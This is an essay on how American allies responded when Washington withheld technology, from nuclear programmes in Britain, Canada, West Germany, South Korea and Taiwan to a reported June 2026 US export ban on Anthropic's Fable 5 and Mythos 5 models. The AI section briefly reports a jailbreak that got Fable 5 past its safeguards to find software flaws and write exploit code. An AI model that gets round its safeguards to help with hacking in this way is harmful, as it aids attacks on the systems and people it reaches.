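Canada had most of what it needed for a bomb and decided not to make one. During the war it supplied and refined uranium for the Manhattan Project and hosted the Montreal Laboratory, where British, Canadian and French scientists designed a small reactor called ZEEP. In September 1945 ZEEP became the first reactor outside the United States to sustain a chain reaction, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012). A larger reactor, NRX, started up in 1947, three years before the first pile at Windscale. A laboratory beside NRX extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel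 until 1954.

C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister responsible for atomic energy, avoided an American refusal by not asking for help. "We never ask for things that are likely to be refused," he told the House of Commons in June 1946, according to The Press' *Canada Could Make Bomb* (1946). He said that thirty Canadians could follow the whole process of atomic energy and that the country could produce a bomb if it wished. TIME's *The Dominion* quoted him as doubting that the military would do it. The policy was older than the ban on sharing atomic information that Congress was about to pass, though Howe may have been making the best of that ban. In August 1945, Evening Post's *Atomic Blast* had reported that Canada chose not to ask for full details of the bomb, for security reasons.

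Canada could also rely on American protection more safely than Britain could, because Soviet bombers on their way to the United States would have had to cross Canada. In the summer of 1950 the Americans stationed between 11 and 15 atomic bombs at Goose Bay in Labrador, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons*. Canada kept supplying the American arsenal, and between 1959 and 1964 it sold the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, enough by weight for about forty bombs like the one used on Nagasaki. In 1965 it limited all its nuclear exports to peaceful uses.

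### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, in return for its sovereignty. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, later told Kennedy that the promise was legally valid only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged".

Adenauer soon had reason to think circumstances were changing. In 1955 NATO simulated a nuclear war over its own territory and estimated more than five million West German casualties. The next year, newspapers reported that Eisenhower might cut the American army and bring many of its troops home from Europe. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Making them in France would have technically kept West Germany's 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. De Gaulle cancelled the project six months later, which left West Germany without a partner.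 It could not easily have developed the weapons alone without its neighbours finding out.

Washington tried to satisfy the West Germans by letting their units train to use American nuclear weapons in wartime, but Americans kept custody of the warheads. The Kennedy administration also promoted a multilateral force, a fleet armed with Polaris missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. Britain and France disliked the idea, and the Soviet Union would not accept it alongside a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Eventually only West Germany wanted the fleet, and the Johnson administration quietly dropped it. In 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group instead, which gave West Germany a say in planning but no weapons of its own.

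In 1969, after a change of government, West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. By then it could have built nuclear weapons quickly. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years its power stations would produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

### South Korea and Taiwan

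South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes mainly because they doubted American protection, and Washington then refused them the equipment to continue. In 1970 Nixon announced that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea, which cut American troops there from about 61,000 to 40,000. President Park Chung-hee had not expected this while South Korean soldiers were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam. That year he set up two agencies to study weapons, including the Agency for Defense Development, which decades later worked on the KF-21's radar. A secret nuclear programme, Project 890, followed in 1972. By 1974 South Korea had contracted a French company to design a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, and was arranging to import a reactor from Canada.

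American diplomats discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme at the end of 1974. Countries that supplied nuclear technology were already nervous because India had tested a nuclear device that May, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The Ford administration threatened to block loans for Kori 2, a planned South Korean nuclear power station, and pressed Canada and France to withdraw their help.

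Accounts differ on whether the United States also threatened to abandon South Korea. People interviewed years later described threats to end the alliance, but Lanoszka found no document containing one. The British ambassador in Seoul recorded at the time that his American colleague said he had orders to tell Park that Washington would cut off all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea if Park went ahead. Ford also assured Park that American troops would stay. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and had given up the French plant by 1976. Carter's plan to withdraw all the troops may have revived South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons in 1977, and the country continued to break international safeguards into the early 1980s.

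Taiwan started its programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. It bought a Canadian research reactor that could produce at least ten kilograms of plutonium a year and tried to buy reprocessing equipment from West Germany. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) describes the American response in the 1970s as a successful and mostly secret campaign, but Washington had to keep returning to the problem. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) reports that Taiwan promised in September 1976 not to develop reprocessing facilities. According to the National Security Archive, American officials found a secret enrichment programme two years later, and their embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open". Taiwan's president complained that the Americans treated his country "in a fashion which few other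 countries would tolerate".

In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an American informant, disappeared from Taiwan. He had told Washington about a secret plant that could have produced plutonium. In March, the Los Angeles Times reported that Taiwan had stopped building the plant under American pressure. Taiwan's Canadian reactor also closed after Washington threatened to stop supplying the heavy water it needed. The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan almost a decade earlier, so it could no longer threaten to withdraw that protection. But it could still cut off supplies and use informants to check what Taiwan was doing.

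### What research says about starting and stopping

The standard explanation is that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat and have no other way to meet it. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, called this the security model and compared it with two others. In the domestic politics model, politicians, officers or scientists promote a bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, a state builds or refrains because of what nuclear weapons symbolise about its modernity and identity. Sagan checked the models against the histories of several programmes and found that each explained some cases well and others poorly.

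The security model does not easily explain why some allies built nuclear weapons and others did not. Canada and West Germany faced the same Soviet Union as Britain and France, and West Germany was the most exposed of the four. West Germany also had a larger economy than Britain by the mid-1960s, which counts against the version of the theory in which strong states build their own weapons and weak ones rely on an ally. The domestic politics model better fits the CEA's role in France and the end of Australia's programme. According to Lanoszka, a new Labor government in Australia ratified the NPT partly because it wanted to spend the money on health care and universities.

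*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries' histories and defends the security model, arguing that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. That may be right, but it makes the model hard to disprove, because a government can describe almost any nuclear decision as a response to a threat.

Researchers have used statistics to test whether an American promise of protection makes a nuclear weapons programme less likely. Many studies track whether a country explores, pursues, acquires or possesses nuclear weapons, using measures described by Gartzke and Kroenig. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined such an analysis with a case study of South Korea and found that guarantees significantly reduce proliferation. Lanoszka, however, cites one study that found countries with a nuclear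 protector were about as likely to have a weapons programme as those without one, and another that found only a weak correlation between alliances and proliferation.

By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered getting nuclear weapons, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. But NATO's members were generally richer, and Moscow controlled its allies more tightly, so the difference may not be evidence against American security guarantees. The data have problems too. According to Lanoszka, some datasets include Indonesia because of what its leaders said, but miss Japan, Italy and West Germany, which acquired sensitive technology while avoiding scrutiny.

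Guarantees also change in quality. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons despite American protection. Lanoszka's explanation is that allies judge a guarantee largely by the American troops on the ground, and start to consider a bomb when those troops leave or seem likely to. He also thinks Washington can prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons more easily than end it.

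Researchers disagree about whether threatening to abandon an ally works. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a security guarantee may need such a threat behind it. His evidence includes a February 1968 meeting in which Johnson's national security adviser warned Rainer Barzel, a senior West German politician, that building nuclear weapons would tear the alliance apart. Lanoszka replies that the West Germans had already decided against a bomb of their own, that Barzel apparently never passed on the warning, and that the chancellor at the time did not sign the NPT anyway. Jonas Schneider, debating Gerzhoy in Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016), *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons*, also thinks Johnson's administration relied on persuasion. Lanoszka is more convincing on the timing of the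 signature, though West German leaders hardly needed a formal threat to know how much they depended on American troops.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller puts more weight on economic sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to a Brown University profile of him. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that this happened partly because Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. Countries that feared sanctions never started programmes, so the United States mostly imposed sanctions on countries that had already decided to endure them. This makes sanctions look ineffective even if the threat of them works.

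To test this, Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) compared countries by how much they depended on the United States and found that dependent ones had become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. His case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan suggest that sanctions can also stop a programme already under way, if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk. Lanoszka objects that Taiwan was running its secret enrichment programme within a year of the new law taking effect. The decline in new programmes could also have other causes, since the NPT came into force in 1970 and many of the countries that could build a bomb had by then decided whether to do so. Still, one reviewer of Miller's later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* found his account of sanctions convincing.

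Scholars have a similar dispute over foreign help with civilian nuclear power. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that such help makes countries more likely to start weapons programmes. Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that power stations bring useful skills, but argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. South Korea fits both arguments. Foreign companies were selling it the means to make plutonium, but the Americans could stop South Korea largely because it wanted their loans for Kori 2.

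### The cases compared

In the table, years run from the American refusal unless it gives another starting point.

| Ally and technology | What Washington refused | What the ally already had | Years to first capability | Cost | Remaining dependence | Did Washington relent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: atomic bomb | Weapons and production information, 1946 | Los Alamos veterans, an approved reactor | 6 | About £100 million, under 0.2% of GDP over five years | American missiles and servicing | Yes, in 1958 |
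| France: nuclear force | Weapons information; later guidance, reactors and computers | Uranium, an atomic agency, plutonium reactors on the way | 5 from the 1954 meeting | About 1% of GDP at its peak, for the whole force | Little, after early reliance on American tankers | Partly and secretly, from 1971 |
| Europe: Ariane | Commercial launches without conditions, 1968 | Europa and Diamant rockets | 11, or 6 from the decision to build | 2.47 billion francs planned, about 0.2% of one year's French GDP | American launches again in 2024 | No; it launched Symphonie on its own terms |
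| Europe: Galileo | Nothing; Europe feared losing GPS | Rockets and a satellite industry | Nearly 15 from approval | About $14 billion, 0.1% of one year's EU GDP | GPS as a backup, consultation over signals | It dropped its opposition by 2004 |
| Japan: fighter | F-22 sales, from 1997 | Experience from the F-2 | None yet; GCAP is due in 2035 | 39 billion yen for the X-2 demonstrator | American F-35s | No, but it sold Japan the F-35 |
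| South Korea: fighter radar | Four F-35 technologies, 2015 | Nine years of radar research | 8 to the radar's first flight on a KF-21 | Under 400 billion won for the radar | American engines | No |
| Turkey: fighter | The F-35, 2019 | Parts factories and the KAAN project | None in service | Unclear; over $9 billion in lost contracts | American engines | On engines in 2026; F-35s only promised |
| Canada: atomic bomb | Weapons information, 1946 | Uranium, reactors and plutonium | Did not try | None | American protection | Partly, in a limited 1959 agreement |
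| West Germany: nuclear weapons | Weapons under its own control | A growing nuclear industry | Did not build | Unknown | American troops and warheads | Partly, through joint planning from 1966 |
| South Korea: nuclear weapons | Foreign reprocessing technology, mid-1970s | A small research reactor | Gave up | Unknown | American troops, loans and fuel | No, but it kept troops there |
| Taiwan: nuclear weapons | Reprocessing and enrichment, from the 1970s | A Canadian research reactor | Gave up | Unknown | American arms and reactor supplies | No |

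### What separated the builders

The allies that succeeded had all begun relevant work before Washington refused them or before they committed to building. An early start was not enough, since Canada was well ahead of France in 1946 and never tried to build. But no ally in the table succeeded after starting from almost nothing. The South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes came closest to starting from nothing, and both had to buy reactors and plants from foreign suppliers that Washington could pressure.

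Builders also had less to lose from American retaliation. France had its own uranium and plutonium, and Britain for a while held ore that the Americans needed. Among the allies that did not build, South Korea wanted American loans and Taiwan needed heavy water. West Germany was in between. It relied on American troops, but it was so important to the defence of Europe that the United States could not easily threaten to withdraw them. In the 1960s the Americans often could not collect the full sums West Germany had promised towards the troops' cost.

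Several allies did not build their own systems because they had an acceptable substitute. Canada had American bombers nearby, Japan could buy the F-35, and Britain still had GPS when it dropped its plan for its own navigation satellites in 2020. A substitute is less acceptable to an ally that wants to control the weapon, as France did when it turned down Polaris.

Comparing Britain with Canada best shows how much the wish for a bomb mattered. Both had worked on the Manhattan Project, and the same law shut them out. British ministers believed that a great power had to have the bomb, while the Canadian minister C. D. Howe saw no good reason even to ask how to make one.

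The nuclear cases may make allies look more willing to give up than they generally are. In South Korea and Taiwan, Washington worked to stop the ally from building anything. It put some pressure on Europe over Galileo but then accepted the system, and it licensed American engines for the South Korean fighter. Allies are more likely to build a technology when Washington only refuses to share it than when Washington is determined to stop them from having it.

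Six nuclear cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. Britain and France depended less on American supplies than South Korea and Taiwan did, but they were also colonial powers and permanent members of the UN Security Council. If two of the six countries share an irrelevant trait, there is a one in fifteen chance that those two are the builders. A historian who tries five such traits, unrelated to one another, has almost a 30% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The order of events within a case is better evidence. South Korea set up its weapons agencies in the year Nixon announced the troop withdrawal, and gave up the French plant after the Americans threatened its loans.

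Some allies that did not build nuclear weapons may still decide to. Dalton (2026) reports that officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing whether it would be so bad if an American ally had its own nuclear weapons.

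## The American cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The United States first tried to limit its allies' access to AI by controlling chip exports. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, among them Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced American chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 of the best chips over three years, although approved companies could exceed that limit. Poland and Portugal were in this middle tier despite belonging to both NATO and the EU.

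The rule also covered the weights of the most capable models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the rule controlled weights rather than models. Foreigners could therefore still use an American model over the internet.

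In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said, among other reasons, that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would damage relations with them. Thirteen months later, the same department barred all foreign nationals, British and Russian alike, from two AI models.

### The restricted release of Mythos

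In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which defenders could repair or attackers could exploit. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, tested Mythos for defence and espionage. In one government test it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

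At first only American organisations could join Glasswing. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, recalled hearing foreign diplomats complain about this before the cut-off. Britain was one of the few countries that could at least evaluate the model. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in the safeguards of a later version.

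The European Union had more legal power than Britain but less access. The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, while AISI cannot compel a company to do anything. Yet in July the Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a foreign government that offers useful testing than to one that might fine it.

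Anthropic later said it would extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The organisations worked in areas such as energy, water, health and telecommunications, and the countries included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, which cites the Financial Times. American officials worried that some partners were too close to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

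### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

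The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or any "foreign person", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Because export controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States, the order covered immigrants working for American companies, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

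Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered people defending allied countries' computer networks.

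Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department tell a single company, by letter, that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain it. The department did not have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments before sending the letter.

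Neither power fit the order well. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not counted the use of software over the internet as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that authority. The regulation on military intelligence applies to named countries of concern, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

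Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter but differed on how fully he had explained himself. Reuters reported that he had noted the risk of Chinese or Russian military intelligence using the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick could cite the risk the regulation requires without offering evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details.

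Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

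Another possible reason for the order is that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) cautions that this account comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. If the account is true, it would explain a ban on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily.

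### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, but none of the questions mentioned allies.

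Lutnick first eased the cut-off on 26 June, in a letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list. Semafor reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter also cleared the foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 while companies in Britain were still waiting for it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

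He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when Glasswing's international partners could use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law required companies to get approval before releasing a model, and the administration's executive order of 2 June had described government review as voluntary.

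In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks, and said that such reviews were not sustainable. This matters for allies because Washington can delay a foreign customer's access to a model for weeks without an order, a legal theory or a formal refusal.

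### How allies bargained

The New York Post reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and that an administration official called exempting any country "completely illogical" (reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph's source gave Britain "zero chance". The British government denied that Starmer had sought an exemption, according to Miller's *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (2026). Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, and the government had reason to hide a failed request, so it is unclear how hard Britain pressed. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for one ally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and they did lift it for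 everyone.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) first reported their main idea, which was to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick, who was at the summit.

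President Macron appealed to American commercial interests, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed out that American and European financial systems were connected, so a poorly defended European bank was also an American problem. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies behave responsibly, which suggests that getting access mattered more to her than arguing.

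The summit produced no agreement. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory. Even if the scheme had succeeded, Washington would have decided who was trusted and could have changed its mind. France had turned down American Polaris missiles in 1963 partly because it doubted that it could use them freely in a crisis. A "trusted partner" would have had less control over a model than France would have had over the missiles, because it would have had an account that Anthropic or the American government could close rather than a copy of the model.

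Allied pressure probably did little to end the ban. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic's progress. He made his first concession to American institutions, and the allies received no separate terms. The arguments at Évian may have made officials more eager to settle, but there is no evidence that they did. The allies also had no rival model to bargain with, whereas in 2004 Europe could offer to change Galileo's signals.

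Leicht's claim that no one in Washington seriously considered the effects abroad is plausible for the day of the order, since the letter did not distinguish between countries. But it cannot explain the following two weeks, because American officials knew by 16 June that allies objected and still restored access for American organisations first.

The EU and several European governments signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led AI alliance, in late June, while the ban was still in force, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The alliance began before the cut-off and aims to build secure supply chains for chips and critical minerals and reduce China's influence over them. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members, and India had joined in February.

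It was consistent of them to join Pax Silica, because the United States needs foreign suppliers too and membership might give them some influence. But membership did not include a right to use American models, and Britain and Japan lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

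By 1 July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU legislation was not negotiable, and that the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it sought access to Mythos. American companies therefore remained each other's main competitors in Europe, and the US government could restrict them all.

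Allies were also concerned about access to models before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc expected them to press for it in private while the official programme barely mentioned it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO members could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first, but moving first was difficult for a member that had to wait for permission.

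Some allies' access worsened after the ban ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations did get it, according to the Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, saw the Financial Times report as "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

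McBride may be right, but Anthropic itself reportedly made the decision about AISI, so it is unclear whether this was a refusal by the United States or a company's choice. The same doubt arose earlier over the GPS encryption chips that an American company would not sell to Europeans.

### The case for the restriction and its critics

Anthropic's own statements supplied much of the case for the restriction. The company described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said on X that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, eventually "a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Uljan Sharka, of the European AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump either. He told Politico that American officials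 "were pushed and forced to take action", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

Officials also had reason to act quickly. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, attackers could have used Fable 5 against hospitals and power grids within hours, while an ordinary export rule takes months to write. A temporary ban that proved unnecessary would do much less harm than a wave of successful attacks. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

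Washington had some reason not to exempt allies. Anthropic could not tell a British user from a Russian one with a British account, so an exemption for Britain might have let in the people Washington most wanted to keep out. But the letter of 26 June weakens this defence, because it cleared foreigners who worked for approved American institutions. Officials were therefore willing to rely on an employer to vet its staff, and they could have approved a British bank or a German power company on the same basis.

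The administration's export policy was also inconsistent. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from using American models. He could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" in either case. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would encourage Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

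Ball had some reason to suspect an attack on Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Trump also called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post, according to The National. But officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with them, to limit GPT-5.6, so the feud cannot explain the whole policy. It may explain why Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request.

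Hoefer was more concerned about the precedent. He argued that if the Commerce Department keeps restricting models through individual letters, its decisions will gradually form a set of rules that nobody has debated. Allies would have no chance to comment on them and no published criteria to meet. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set these controls instead of having them imposed.

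Kerry compared the cut-off with the Snowden affair of 2013, which he had dealt with as acting commerce secretary. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about PRISM, an American programme that collected foreigners' internet communications from American companies. President Obama reassured Americans that PRISM did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The White House treated the leak only as a security matter until Kerry and others pressed it to consider the commercial damage. It later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States.

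The comparison is persuasive about how long distrust can last. Obama's reassurance and Lutnick's order both grouped allies with all other foreigners, and Kerry thinks that treating allies like adversaries will push them to respond in kind. But Europeans kept using American technology after 2013. Nolan cites estimates from European institutions that, thirteen years later, more than four-fifths of the EU's technology and 70% of its cloud services still came from outside the bloc. The Snowden affair led to lawsuits, new laws and some European data centres, but it did not produce a European company able to replace the American providers.

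The 2026 cut-off gave allies a stronger practical reason to build their own technology than fear of American surveillance had. A European company could keep using an American email service that it believed the National Security Agency was reading, but it could not use Fable 5 at all between 12 June and 1 July. Sandra Wachter, a technology professor at Oxford, said that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it. Within days, French, German and Finnish politicians called for Europe to develop its own models, or to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain. However, customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, and they had Fable 5 back within three weeks.

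## The AI programmes allies launched or enlarged in 2026

Much of what European politicians demanded after the June cut-off was already under way. On 3 June, nine days before Anthropic received its order, the European Commission published a package of laws and plans to make the EU less dependent on foreign chips, cloud services and AI. Jahangir (2026) noted in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that the package had been delayed several times, so officials had been working on it long before anyone lost access to Fable 5.

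### The EU's technology sovereignty package

*European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the European Commission document that introduces the package, criticises "unjustified or wide-ranging export controls" and countries that use trade as a weapon, but names no country. The Commission was therefore guarding against a refusal that had not yet happened, as European governments had done with Galileo. Two days earlier the EU had signalled that it would align with Pax Silica, so the Commission was not breaking with Washington.

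The package contains two proposed laws, neither of which would itself produce an AI model. The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four tiers, partly by who owns and controls them, and would deny sensitive government contracts to providers that fall short. The Chips Act 2.0 would let Brussels put some chip orders ahead of others in a shortage, even if that overrode existing contracts.

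According to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils legislative package on tech sovereignty*, the Commission estimates that the EU needs €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €120 billion for semiconductors by 2035. It wants a further €100 billion for cloud and AI projects, including very large computing centres called gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. These sums total €422 billion, about what the EU spends in 19 months on IT products and services, most of them American. The total excludes energy, which data centres use heavily and where the Commission sees an investment gap of €400 billion a year.

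Nobody has promised most of this money. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the figures as mostly "mobilisation targets", which the Commission hopes to reach by using public funds to attract private investors. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that "taxpayers cannot foot this bill alone". She opened a consultation on how to pay for the rest. TelecomTV's *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty ‘package’* found "no sign of any capital commitments".

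The EU's first Chips Act, in force since 2023, suggests that such targets may be missed. Governments and companies announced about €80 billion of investment under it, of which about €52 billion is going ahead. The Act aimed to double the EU's share of the chip market to 20% by 2030, but the EU still makes around 10% of the world's chips. The €422 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs rather than a total of announced investments, so an even smaller share of it may be invested.

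On 25 November the Commission made a more concrete proposal for a €50 billion fund that would buy direct stakes in European AI and quantum computing companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*). The EU's existing fund for growing technology companies has €5 billion. Virkkunen had already called for a large European investment fund on 3 June, so the cut-off did not inspire the proposal, though it may have enlarged or hastened it. Even if the EU's governments and parliament approve the fund in full, it would cover less than an eighth of the €422 billion.

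### A European open model

EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, is the EU programme closest to a rival for American language models. On 19 June the Commission chose it as the only winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, according to *Sovereign Compute* in the newsletter aicentral. The consortium must build a model with 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. Anyone will be able to download and run it.

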